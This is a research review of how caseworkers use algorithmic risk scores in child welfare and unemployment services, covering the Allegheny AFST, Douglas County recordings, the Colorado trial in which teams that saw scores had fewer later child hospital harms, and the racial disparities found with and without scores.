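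In later interviews, even requesting medical records proved complicated, because an unemployed person may take the request as a sign of distrust. A caseworker may therefore wait until they know each other better. This makes the votes a poor guide to which tasks an agency should automate. The votes do suggest that caseworkers wanted software whose advice would help them persuade managers to pay for a medical assessment, or a client to accept an internship. A forecast of long-term unemployment is not much help with either, because it gives no argument for any particular step.

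### When an assessment also sets the pay

Saxena and Guha spent two years at a private agency that provides child-welfare services for the state of Wisconsin. They observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff members, most of them experienced. Much of their account concerns CANS, a 104-item assessment of a foster child's needs and strengths.

CANS began as a way for professionals to develop a shared understanding of a child and plan care. The state then used the same answers to calculate which mental health services the child should get, what level of foster home was suitable and how much the foster parents would be paid. Caseworkers repeated the assessment every six months. If a child had become calmer, perhaps because the foster parents had taken her to therapy and helped her make friends, the payment fell.

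Staff responded by changing the answers. Some exaggerated a child's problems so that foster parents would get enough money to keep the child, since another move could be harmful and good homes were scarce. Others gave in to foster parents who expected the same rate they had received for a previous child. One supervisor said that case managers were "being pressured into scoring children higher". New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to change the answers without attracting attention. When the calculation recommended a residential centre with no free places, staff altered the scores to fit whatever home they could find.

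The caseworkers understood that they had to describe the child accurately and keep her in a stable home, but with payments this low they could not always do both. The ambiguity lay in the form, which was supposed to be a clinical description but also served as a claim for money. Saxena and Guha do not count how often staff altered answers, and the caseworkers naturally describe their own motives sympathetically. Whatever those motives were, Saxena and Guha report that children were sent to services they did not need and that the records no longer reflected their real condition. A model later trained on those records will base its predictions partly on what a foster home cost.

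### Illinois and the children with a 100% chance of harm

An unclear division of work can also leave nobody checking the score. In Allegheny County, the designers meant the written reasons for overrides partly to reveal mistakes in the scores. Supervisors said they usually heard nothing back. The replies they did get tended to defend the score, and one participant told Kawakami and colleagues that "we are told why we're wrong". Some workers stopped sending comments. A data team that receives fewer complaints may conclude that the model has improved. Similarly, the Australian lawyers and policy staff each assumed that the other group understood the automatic cancellations.

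A private supplier adds another party that can make such assumptions. Child-welfare agencies in several states adopted Rapid Safety Feedback, a program from Eckerd, a Florida nonprofit. *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, an article on the website of the technology company CAI, describes it as a process for reviewing open cases, whereas the AFST screens new reports. In December 2017, David Jackson and Gary Marx reported in the Chicago Tribune that the program had estimated a 90% or greater chance of death or serious injury for more than 4,100 Illinois children, and a 100% chance within two years for 369 children.

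It is hard to say what a caseworker should have done with such a warning. Taken literally, a 100% chance of death or serious injury would require her to remove the child from the home that day. But a judge would want evidence of what was happening in the home, which a percentage does not provide, and an agency could not treat thousands of children as emergencies at once. If the warning only meant that someone should reread the file, it was far too alarming. A caseworker who reread the file, found nothing and left the child at home would still have a prediction of near-certain harm in the records, and could expect the blame if the child was later harmed.

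Someone should have questioned the numbers. If they had been accurate, roughly 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or been seriously injured within two years, which the agency could hardly have missed. A model of rare events should not rate the outcome as certain for hundreds of individual children. Either the figures were not probabilities or the model was badly wrong. Eckerd knew the model, the state kept the records and the caseworkers knew the families, so each could have assumed that one of the others was better placed to notice the problem.

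Accounts of why Illinois dropped the program differ. According to the Tribune, the agency's director, Beverly Walker, said it did not seem to be predicting much. Saxena and Guha list Illinois among the places that ended predictive programs because of worse outcomes for families and racial bias. Kawakami and colleagues cite the Tribune's article as an example of tools that failed because of concerns among affected communities or social workers. Walker's explanation is the most direct, although an official who ends a troubled contract has an obvious interest in blaming the product. Poor prediction was reason enough to stop, but even with good predictions, the state would still have needed to tell caseworkers what to do when they received one.

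### Does vagueness protect judgement?

Some vagueness might be useful. If a county wrote down exactly how to treat every score, the score would become a rule, and screeners could no longer consider facts that its writers had not foreseen. Flügge and colleagues describe a Danish caseworker whose client had used cannabis for years. Addiction alone did not excuse the client from looking for work, but the caseworker registered her as on sick leave so that she could begin treatment. Under a stricter procedure, the caseworker might have had to penalise her.

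Secrecy about the model can be defended on similar grounds. The Wisconsin staff changed their answers because they knew how the answers were used to set amounts of money, and Allegheny's designers feared much the same thing.

The Danish caseworker, however, does not seem to have been confused about her role. She knew the rule, knew how far she could stretch it and told the client what she was doing. An agency can give that kind of freedom openly. The instruction "Decide on the allegation, and ignore any score from 10 to 14" clearly leaves the whole decision to the screener. An unclear instruction protects a confident screener with a sympathetic supervisor, but a nervous colleague will probably follow the score, so a family's outcome depends on which screener takes the call.

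Jackson and Schuler's pooled results also suggest that clarity and freedom are compatible. People with more autonomy reported less role ambiguity (−0.39), and so did people in workplaces with more written rules and procedures (−0.49). The strongest association was with feedback from other people (−0.58), which the Allegheny workers said they lacked. Written rules had almost no relationship with role conflict (−0.11), which fits the Wisconsin case, where a clearer manual would not have raised the payments. These are correlations from questionnaires completed before 1985, so they cannot show that clearer rules would help caseworkers who use risk scores. The results for written rules came from only nine samples and varied widely.

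The argument for secrecy is stronger, but it applies mainly where staff enter the information that determines the result, as with CANS. Most of the AFST's data come from existing county records that screeners cannot easily change. The secrecy did not stop them from experimenting with the other inputs, and it made many of them distrust the tool.

The Wisconsin agency had a clearer arrangement for 7ei, the assessment its staff preferred to CANS. It trained caseworkers in the ideas behind the tool and held regular meetings to discuss each family's scores. Only one person on each team learned the detailed scoring criteria and ran the discussion, so the others could concentrate on the child. A falling score in one area led to a consultation with a clinical supervisor and a list of next steps. Staff said this improved their decisions, but Saxena and Guha had no comparison group, and 7ei tracks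 a family's progress instead of predicting an event. The arrangement also took a lot of training and staff time, which an agency that buys a score to cope with a heavy workload may not have.

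## How caseworkers respond to scores

Some caseworkers follow a score even when the evidence in the case file contradicts it, which is called automation bias. Others take the score seriously but adjust for it when they know something that suggests it is wrong, and some ignore it. Still others show selective adherence, which means they follow a score mainly when it agrees with what they already believe, for instance about an ethnic group.

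All these responses can lead to the same decision. A screener who investigates a report that scored 18 may have deferred to the number, or may have reached the same view from the family's records, which the score largely summarises. Before August 2016 no screener in Allegheny County could see a score, but researchers later calculated what the scores would have been. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the share of reports investigated already rose with these scores, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.98 once screeners could see the scores, so most of the agreement existed before the tool was introduced.

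A researcher cannot tell the responses apart without knowing what the caseworker would have done if the score had been different. The table compares how a hypothetical caseworker handles the same report with a low score and with a high one.

| Response | If the rest of the file is unclear | If the rest of the file points clearly one way |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring | Her decision changes with the score | Her decision changes with the score |
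| Correcting | Her decision changes with the score | She follows the file both times |
| Ignoring | Her decision stays the same | Her decision stays the same |
| Selectively adhering | She follows whichever score fits her existing belief | She may follow a score that fits her belief, against the file |

A software fault in Allegheny County accidentally gave screeners false scores, creating conditions similar to a test that nobody could ethically run on real families deliberately.

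### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

After the AFST's launch, some of the database queries that supplied the model wrongly returned zero, so many families got the wrong score, usually one that was too low. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still open the correct records. The county fixed the problem in February 2019, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022).

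In an earlier paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores screeners saw with scores recalculated from the correct data. They used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 in which staff were free to decide whether to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had just followed the displayed score, the two shares would have been about the same. Investigators offered services in more than half of the under-scored cases they looked into, compared with 15% of the others, so the screeners' extra caution was probably justified.

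A screener who listened to the caller and read the records would have done equally well on these cases without looking at the score, let alone suspecting a fault in it. The comparison therefore rules out blind deference to the score, but it does not show whether screeners corrected the score's errors or ignored it.

The change after the launch is better evidence that screeners used the tool. Among reports whose correct score put them in the mandatory category, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while the share for all reports stayed around 45%. Fogliato and colleagues checked whether screening had already been changing and found much the same pattern in 2015 as in the months of 2016 before the launch.

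Automation bias can cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false alarm. Fogliato and colleagues looked for both, but they also found a weakness in the earlier comparison. They could partly predict from the details of a case whether its score would be wrong, so the fault was not random. Families whose scores were too low might have been in more danger than even their correct scores indicated, and screeners might have been responding to that danger.

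The researchers looked at both the screening decisions and what investigators later decided. They compared reports with the same correct score and adjusted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. If screeners had followed the displayed score, they would have investigated these reports less often. Once investigated, the under-scored reports had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. This is good evidence that screeners avoided errors of omission.

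The evidence on false alarms is less reassuring. Sometimes the screen showed a mandatory flag that the correct score did not justify. In the 2020 analysis, staff investigated 57% of these reports, compared with 66% of all flagged reports, which looks as though they corrected some of the errors. When the later analysis compared wrongly flagged reports with similar unflagged ones, the flag seemed to make an investigation more likely, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. However, only 41 reports had a wrong flag, and neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

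Both findings could be right, because staff may doubt false flags more often than true ones and still act on some false ones. Closing a flagged report also required a supervisor's approval, so a screener might have investigated to avoid asking for it. That screener would have been deferring to a rule or a supervisor rather than trusting the score, though the family would be investigated in either case.

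The fault sometimes removed a flag that should have appeared, yet staff investigated these reports about as often as correctly flagged ones. The flag alone therefore cannot explain why investigations of high-risk reports increased after the launch. One reason staff still investigated the unflagged reports is that most of them showed fairly high scores, and only 10% of the scores were wrong by more than five points. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that the tool may have made screeners pay more attention to a family's history in general. If so, the tool could influence a decision even when its score was wrong.

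Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child-protection workers who had a risk score investigated the highest-scored children no more often than before, but the children they chose to investigate turned out to be more vulnerable. Counting how often workers agree with the score would miss this effect.

### Experienced and newer screeners

Many of the screeners who coped well with the fault had learned the job before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would do the same. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this using 28,736 reports that 76 Allegheny screeners handled between December 2016 and December 2019. They classed 11 screeners as senior because they had handled at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. They classed 16 as junior because they had started after the launch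 and handled at least 300 reports, and the other 49 as temporary staff. The average score was about 13 in all three groups, so no group had noticeably riskier cases by the tool's measure.

Junior screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely than senior screeners' did. When allegations and families were similar, each extra point on the score raised a junior screener's likelihood of investigating by about 1.1 percentage points and a senior screener's by about 0.8.

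Senior screeners investigated more reports than juniors at every score, and the gap was widest at the bottom of the scale. The study estimates that a junior was almost ten percentage points less likely than a senior to investigate a report that scored 1, but only about four points less likely to investigate one that scored 20. Juniors' decisions therefore varied more with the score. This could mean that they relied more on the tool, but the difference is small and has other possible explanations. Seniors may have heard something worrying in calls that scored low. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners, and the score may not capture that complexity.

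Temporary staff followed the scores no more closely than senior staff did, which also does not fit a simple account of experience. The temporary category included everyone who fell short of the 300-report minimums, so it may have mixed beginners with people who had done other casework for years.

The fault provides a better test, because heavy reliance on the score should have made junior screeners worse at coping with wrong ones. But outside the mandatory category, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. Junior screeners may have followed the score a little more in general, but they were no more easily misled by an underestimate. However, they shared an office with colleagues who had worked without a score, and results might differ in an agency where nobody remembers doing so.

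### Algorithms, experts and stereotypes

Experiments with invented cases can control factors that the Allegheny researchers could not. In the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave 605 people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the human expert's.

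That result shows only whether participants trusted the algorithm more than the expert. If they trusted both equally and too much, this would not count as automation bias in the experiment. But a caseworker's trusting a score too much affects a family in much the same way whether or not the caseworker would have trusted an expert as readily.

A second experiment, with 904 people, repeated the test and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. An agency could easily overlook this bias, because each participant who followed the prediction could cite it in support of the decision, and the bias appeared only when the researchers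 compared how participants treated the two groups.

The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which they suspected had made officials more alert to discrimination. Officials may also differ from the public in other ways, and people may behave more carefully in a survey than at the end of a long shift.

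Using data on real decisions in Allegheny, Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners investigated reports about Black children more often than reports about other children with the same score. They found no clear difference between the two groups in how screeners responded to scores and flags, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

### Team meetings in Douglas County

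All these studies infer what people were thinking from what they decided. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of the discussions themselves. It covers 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers decided whether to investigate 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had recorded 52 meetings but lost 11 of the recordings.

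The county's tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide, uses the same 1 to 20 scale as the AFST and also predicts removal from home within two years. The model uses 460 items from child-welfare and public-benefit records. Its developers trained it on data from the Denver area, excluding Douglas County, and left out parents' criminal records. At the time of the study, a child with a score below 9 had a less than 5% chance of removal, and a child with a score of 20 had a 35% chance.

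For a trial, the county randomly chose which teams could see the score. All staff had attended a three-hour training session, where they learned that the score used past records, did not take the new report into account and did not require them to do anything. They received no technical training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. They went through the family's history, read the new allegation and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score opened it only after this discussion, and were supposed to consider it before making their final decision. Because these teams had already said what they intended to do, the researchers could see whether the score changed their minds.

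When the score agreed with the team, staff accepted it and moved on. One caseworker said, "If your decision is supported, you're good." The researchers never heard anyone question a score that matched the team's view.

Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated caseworkers, and the teams that most needed advice often got them. One team could not decide whether the evidence justified an investigation, so it checked the score, but the score was 8 and didn't help. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. The screen also showed the predicted removal rate for each score. A team could have agreed to investigate above a certain rate, but the researchers never heard one discuss this. The rates differed only moderately in the middle of the scale, so they might not have helped much.

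Teams engaged most with a score when they disagreed with it, but they usually talked about what might be wrong with it rather than reconsidering their decision. Several caseworkers objected that the scores relied too heavily on the past. In one case, a child had been hurt in an altercation with their mother, and a caseworker guessed that without the family's earlier records the score "would be a 1". Another team closed a report despite its score of 19, because the agency had already investigated the old concerns behind the score.

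Staff also thought the model gave too much weight to certain factors, especially alcohol. When parents accused of alcohol abuse had been sober for two weeks, the team assumed the drinking had inflated the score. At other times the team knew something about the family that was missing from the model's data. Staff justified closing four reports by pointing out that the family was already in contact with social workers or that a parent had been referred to a counsellor. In another case they thought the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight, whereas the new concern was about a step-parent.

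Some of these are good reasons to depart from a score. The model had no information about the new report, so a team that knew about a fresh injury had important evidence that the score didn't reflect. The remarks about alcohol were guesses, because nobody in the room knew how much weight the model gave it. Some staff also wrongly assumed that parents' court records affected the score.

The larger problem is that staff looked for these weaknesses only when they disagreed with the score. A score that agrees with their decision is based on the same old records and omits the same new allegation. This resembles selective adherence, except that the teams had usually decided before they saw the score. In those cases, a score that agreed could make them more confident but could not have caused the decision.

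Eiermann and colleagues then tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no significant association (β = −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). Each extra point on the score went with about 2% lower odds of an investigation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took this to confirm that scores seldom led teams to reconsider.

The recordings are stronger evidence for that conclusion than the regression. In Allegheny, decisions were correlated with scores that nobody had seen, so neither the presence nor the absence of a correlation shows whether scores influence decisions. The regression estimate is also imprecise. Within its margin of error, a ten-point rise in the score could cut the odds of an investigation by more than half or increase them by about 80%.

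The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the final decision. One report alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial details, and the team had decided to close it. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker brought up the child's lacerations again. They might have come from scratching, but nobody could rule out abuse, and the team reversed its decision. The other report alleged sexual abuse. The team had planned to close it because the child already had another open report, but the score was 20, and a caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable". The team alerted the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a single investigation of both reports.

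In both cases the score led staff to revisit a doubt they already had. Neither team treated the number as evidence of abuse. This is roughly how designers of advisory scores hope they will be used, although the study cannot show whether either child was in danger.

The researchers did not find open resistance to the tool. Staff consulted it as instructed and sometimes guessed the score before opening it. But the recordings come from a single county, soon after it introduced the tool. The county has since updated the tool, and the teams began meeting online during the pandemic. Staff also knew about the cameras, and one remarked that the researchers were "watching us". The transcripts would miss any doubts that caseworkers kept to themselves, such as unease about a high score. The county's privacy rules prevent other researchers from checking the transcripts.

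### Why the responses differ

The tool changed many more decisions in Allegheny than the recordings suggest it did in Douglas County. The timing of the score may be one reason. Douglas County teams saw it after they had agreed on a decision, so changing the decision meant telling colleagues they had been wrong. Allegheny screeners saw it after entering the details of the call but before making a recommendation to a supervisor. An agency that wants independent judgement might therefore ask for a decision before revealing the score, though Fogliato and colleagues note that experiments with this method have had mixed results. A high score also had no formal consequence in Douglas County, whereas in Allegheny it could bring a mandatory flag and require a supervisor's approval.

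Workload may matter too. Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely too much on decision aids when tasks are complex or time is short. Researchers also named lack of time as one reason Polish labour clerks almost never changed a computed profile. Allegheny screeners typically spent 25 to 35 minutes on a call and its paperwork, and several people on a Douglas team discussed each report, so neither office is a good guide to what a caseworker would do alone with a long queue. No study here compared the same staff under light and heavy workloads, so it is only a reasonable guess that workload affects how they use scores.

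Much of the research on automation bias also comes from settings such as aircraft cockpits, where a pilot can often identify a false warning by checking the instruments, whereas a caseworker cannot check whether a court will remove a child two years from now. In forecasting tasks, researchers have more often found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion: people stop using a model after they see it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Douglas staff criticised individual scores but kept consulting the tool, so algorithm aversion does not describe them well either.

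Fear of missing a dangerous case may explain why staff treat high and low scores differently. A caseworker who closes a report will be questioned if the child is later badly hurt, but a needless investigation rarely attracts the same attention. Both reversed decisions in Douglas County increased scrutiny, and in the wider trial, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports. In Allegheny, Cheng and Chouldechova found that screeners were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when the same score was correct. When it was too high, their likelihood of investigating fell by less than 4 points. Screeners may have found overestimates harder to spot, or they may have noticed them and investigated anyway.

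Caution is only part of the explanation, because Allegheny's screeners also investigated a smaller share of the reports below the mandatory level after the tool arrived, down from 61% to 49% in Fogliato and colleagues' data. The county could investigate only so many families, so each extra visit to a high-scoring family left less time for the others.

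## Whether caseworker and score decide better together than apart

Whether Allegheny County's shift towards investigating high-scoring families was an improvement depends on what happened to the children and families afterwards. Agencies that let caseworkers overrule a score expect them to catch its mistakes, but they can also overrule a score that was right.

### When an override helps

Suppose the only choice is whether to investigate a report, each report has a right answer, and both kinds of error are equally bad. If a caseworker agrees with the score, her power to overrule it changes nothing. If she disagrees, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree about *n* reports and she is right about a share *p* of them, her overrides correct *np* errors and introduce *n*(1 − *p*), a net reduction of *n*(2*p* − 1) errors. Her overrides therefore reduce errors overall only if she is right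 in more than half of the disagreements.

A caseworker who would be less accurate than the score across all reports can still improve on it if she overrules it only when she knows something it leaves out, such as a fresh injury. A more skilled colleague can make the results worse by overruling it on weak hunches.

In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 reports, and following the score alone would give the right decision in 800. Caseworkers overrule the score 100 times, rightly in 65 cases and wrongly in 35, which raises the number of correct decisions to 830. The table separates the overrides by direction, and its last two columns express the net benefit in needless investigations avoided.

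| Override (invented figures) | Right | Wrong | Net benefit if both errors are equally bad | Net benefit if a missed case is nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a report the score would investigate | 60 | 15 | +45 | −75 |
| Investigating a report the score would close | 5 | 20 | −15 | +25 |
| All overrides | 65 | 35 | +30 | −50 |

On balance, the caseworkers spare 40 families a needless investigation but miss ten more cases of abuse than they would by following the score. If missing a case is more than four times as bad as investigating a family needlessly, the agency would do better to follow the score, although it would make more mistakes in total.

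If a missed case is *k* times as bad as a needless investigation, a caseworker should close a report against the score only if her chance of being right is above *k*/(*k* + 1). She should investigate against the score if that chance is above 1/(*k* + 1). When *k* is 9, these thresholds are 90% and 10%. An agency that wants to judge its staff's overrides therefore has to choose a value for *k*, which data can't determine.

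Researchers have to find out whether the caseworker or the score was right, and in child protection they often can't. They have therefore mostly compared what happened to children when staff had a score with what happened when they did not.

### Hospital admissions in a Colorado trial

The most informative of these comparisons is the field experiment in *Better Together?*, which ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. Software randomly assigned families, with 4,681 children in all, to have their score shown to the team or hidden from it. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group. The score predicted removal from home within two years and did not use the new allegation. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, and they investigated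 about 30% of reports in both groups.

Grimon and Mills then obtained statewide hospital records, which the model's developers had not used. They combined six counts into an index of harm: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, substance-related visits, diagnosed maltreatment, and assault or self-harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for the rest. Injury admissions fell by 21%, with a margin of error from a 43% fall to a 2% rise.

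This evidence is encouraging but fragile. The main result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and none of the six counts reaches it alone, although all six fell. The researchers had chosen the six counts in advance but not the way of combining them. Their most striking result, a 60% fall in the share of children in the worst 1% of the index, came from an unplanned analysis. They used that result to estimate that the tool, which cost about $280,000 over two years, led to about 20 fewer severely harmed children and saved at least $1.25 million in public money.

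One check supports the finding. For 11% of the children in the group with scores, the team tried to open the score but it was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as the children in the group without scores.

The benefit seems to have come from teams choosing better among children with similar scores. It did not come from obeying the score, since teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. When teams had the score, the children whose reports they closed later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Random assignment gave both groups the same mix of danger at the start, so less harm among these children implies that teams with the score sent more of the endangered children for investigation. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared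 with 6% without the score.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by summarising a family's history, which freed the team to think about what had changed. Gains were concentrated in complicated reports, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Counting overrides misses this kind of help because it treats every disagreement between caseworker and score as a mistake by one or the other.

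The trial could not test the score on its own. Whatever the score, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse and rules out investigating an allegation that does not amount to abuse or neglect. The researchers simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. The simulation favoured the score by assuming that children outside that 30% whom staff had investigated would have been no worse off without the visit. Teams with the score still did slightly better than the simulated policy, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore gives experimental evidence that staff choose better with a score than without one, and much weaker evidence that they choose better than the score would alone.

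A second simulation examined a rule like Allegheny's original mandatory screen-in. Among children who scored 20 and whose reports staff closed without seeing the score, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When staff had seen the score, later harm was only 0.1 above (p = 0.07 for the difference). A mandatory rule might have protected some children before staff had the tool, but would have added little afterwards.

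### Two other randomised trials

In Douglas County, also in Colorado, a year-long trial began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman evaluated it. Grimon and Mills, summarising an earlier version of the evaluation, report that discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and its design blurred the comparison between families over time, because the county assigned scores to teams on particular days. One team might discuss a family without a score in March, and another might discuss the same family with one in June.

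Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three evaluators, call the tool's impact modest and suggest that staff limited it by discounting scores they disagreed with. They may be right, but the trial could not have detected a benefit to children, so it does not rule one out.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Staff decisions moved towards the score, with foster-care placements and services increasing for the children at highest predicted risk and changing little for the others. Reports of further maltreatment fell.

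Reports may have fallen because children were safer, or because children placed in foster care no longer lived in the homes that a teacher or neighbour might report. Placements could therefore reduce reports even if the supervisors' judgement had not improved. The results may also differ from those of the larger Colorado trial because the two trials studied different decisions. The Colorado teams saw the score only when choosing whether to investigate, whereas the Northampton trial concerned investigations and what followed from them.

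### Morning and afternoon teams

Another county, a large one in the western United States, introduced a score in December 2021. Because of a technical limit in the software, only teams that met in the morning could see it, not those that met in the afternoon, which by accident created something close to an experiment. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied the result in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. They had about 130,000 records, each for one child in one report, but their main estimates use only 6,845 of them. Vaithianathan also helped to design the AFST.

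They conclude that the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk reports, did not increase investigations of high-risk ones, and moved some families to a less intrusive kind of assessment. With the fullest set of controls, the share investigated fell by about nine percentage points for low- and medium-category reports and changed less for other reports. The effects faded over time even though more teams consulted the score.

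This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The average score was 11 in both sessions, but morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, and nobody can tell how much of that gap existed before the tool was introduced. Haim and Vaithianathan say they compared changes over time between the two sessions, which would account for any earlier gap, but they later acknowledge that unreliable timestamps made this impossible.

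The study's results also vary with the part of the data analyzed. In one comparison, the share of children reported again within two years was 56% where teams had used the tool and 51% where they had not. In another, the share was three percentage points lower with the tool. The finding that effects faded matters to any agency planning to rely on voluntary use, but the study does not settle whether children benefited.

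Haim and Vaithianathan also found that following the score would have predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did. They suggest investigating high-scoring cases unless a team gives reasons not to. That would make the county's system similar to Allegheny's. Researchers have mainly studied how Allegheny's system affects racial disparities.

### Racial disparities with and without the score

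Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 discretionary reports in Allegheny County from before and after the AFST's launch. Before the launch, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterward. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations and families, it narrowed from 6.4 points to about 3.3.

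The change was largest, at 6 points, among reports scoring 18 to 20, where the software usually preselects an investigation. A default leaves screeners less room to treat similar families differently. The researchers also found less variation between screeners after the launch. The overall gap later widened again in the yearly figures, but the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted. All these estimates assume that investigation rates for the two groups would have moved in parallel without the tool.

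In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) used data from the AFST's first two years to simulate a policy of following its score. According to an article carried by the Pulitzer Center, following the score would have sent two-thirds of Black children and about half of all others for investigation, if a similar share of calls had been selected overall. The gap in the actual decisions was less than half as large.

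| Who decides in Allegheny County | Gap in investigation rates, Black and White children | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 10.9 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| Screeners with the score | About 7.6 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| Screeners with the score | 9 points | Cheng and colleagues |
| The score alone (simulated) | 20 points | Cheng and colleagues |

News reports have used these studies on opposite sides of the argument about the AFST, but their numbers are compatible. The two teams agree that screeners produced a smaller gap with the score than they had before it was introduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the score-only policy is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. Their objection is fair when someone cites the 20-point gap as an effect of the AFST. The simulation is still useful to a county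 considering stricter defaults or fewer screeners.

The Colorado trial points the same way, but on very little data, since only 170 of its children were Black. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were about equal. Some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Differences in later harm between advantaged and disadvantaged groups also appeared to shrink by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but Grimon and Mills traced that result to an error in how their software handled the calculation.

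Under their simulated score-only policy, significantly more Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated than when staff decided alone. Income may matter as much as race here. Haim and Vaithianathan cite Parker and colleagues, who found that using risk models after screening increased investigations of poorer families in some counties but reduced disparities in others in the same state.

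Equal investigation rates may be unfair if children in one group face more danger, because narrowing the gap could leave some of them unprotected. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also compared Black and White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They estimated that the gap in investigation rates between these children fell from roughly 9–10 percentage points to 6–7. However, they had to measure this potential by whether children left at home were placed in foster care within six months.

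### Judging a decision by what the agency did next

Removal is an awkward test for researchers to use in judging an agency's choices, because it depends on what the agency itself finds and decides. If a screener closes a report and the child is later hurt, but nobody calls the county again, the records will show no removal and the closure will look correct. If the screener had ordered an investigation, the caseworker might have found grounds for removal, and the decision to investigate would have looked correct.

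The same problem affects comparisons between staff and scores. A score built to predict removals should predict them better than people do, particularly if those people are trying to do something else. Cheng and colleagues found that the AFST predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than screeners did, but that screeners were aiming at different outcomes. If accuracy is measured by how well removals are predicted, a county could improve it by repeating its past decisions, including bad ones, more consistently.

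Rittenhouse and colleagues examined whether the AFST had reduced mistakes. They counted a closed report as a mistake if a child was removed within six months, and an investigation as a mistake if no child was. Both kinds of mistake became less common for both groups after the launch.

| Share of discretionary reports | Black children, before | Black children, after | White children, before | White children, after |
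|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but followed by a removal | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Investigated, with no removal | 42.8% | 41.2% | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| Investigated, with no allegation substantiated | 24.8% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% |

The middle row counts an investigation as needless even if it helped a family avoid a removal. The last row avoids that problem but relies on the findings of the county's own investigators. As a check, the researchers looked at abuse reports, which staff must investigate whatever the score. Needless investigations became more common among these reports over the same period, so a general trend does not explain the fall among other reports. The researchers could not check mistaken closures this way, because staff never close an abuse report at screening.

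An earlier evaluation, commissioned by Allegheny County from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, was less favourable on that point. Cheng and colleagues report that it found that decisions became more accurate for investigated children but possibly slightly less accurate for children whose reports staff closed. It also found that racial disparities in accuracy might have worsened. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), part of the gain in accuracy disappeared over time. The two evaluations disagree most about closed reports, which are the hardest cases for researchers to observe.

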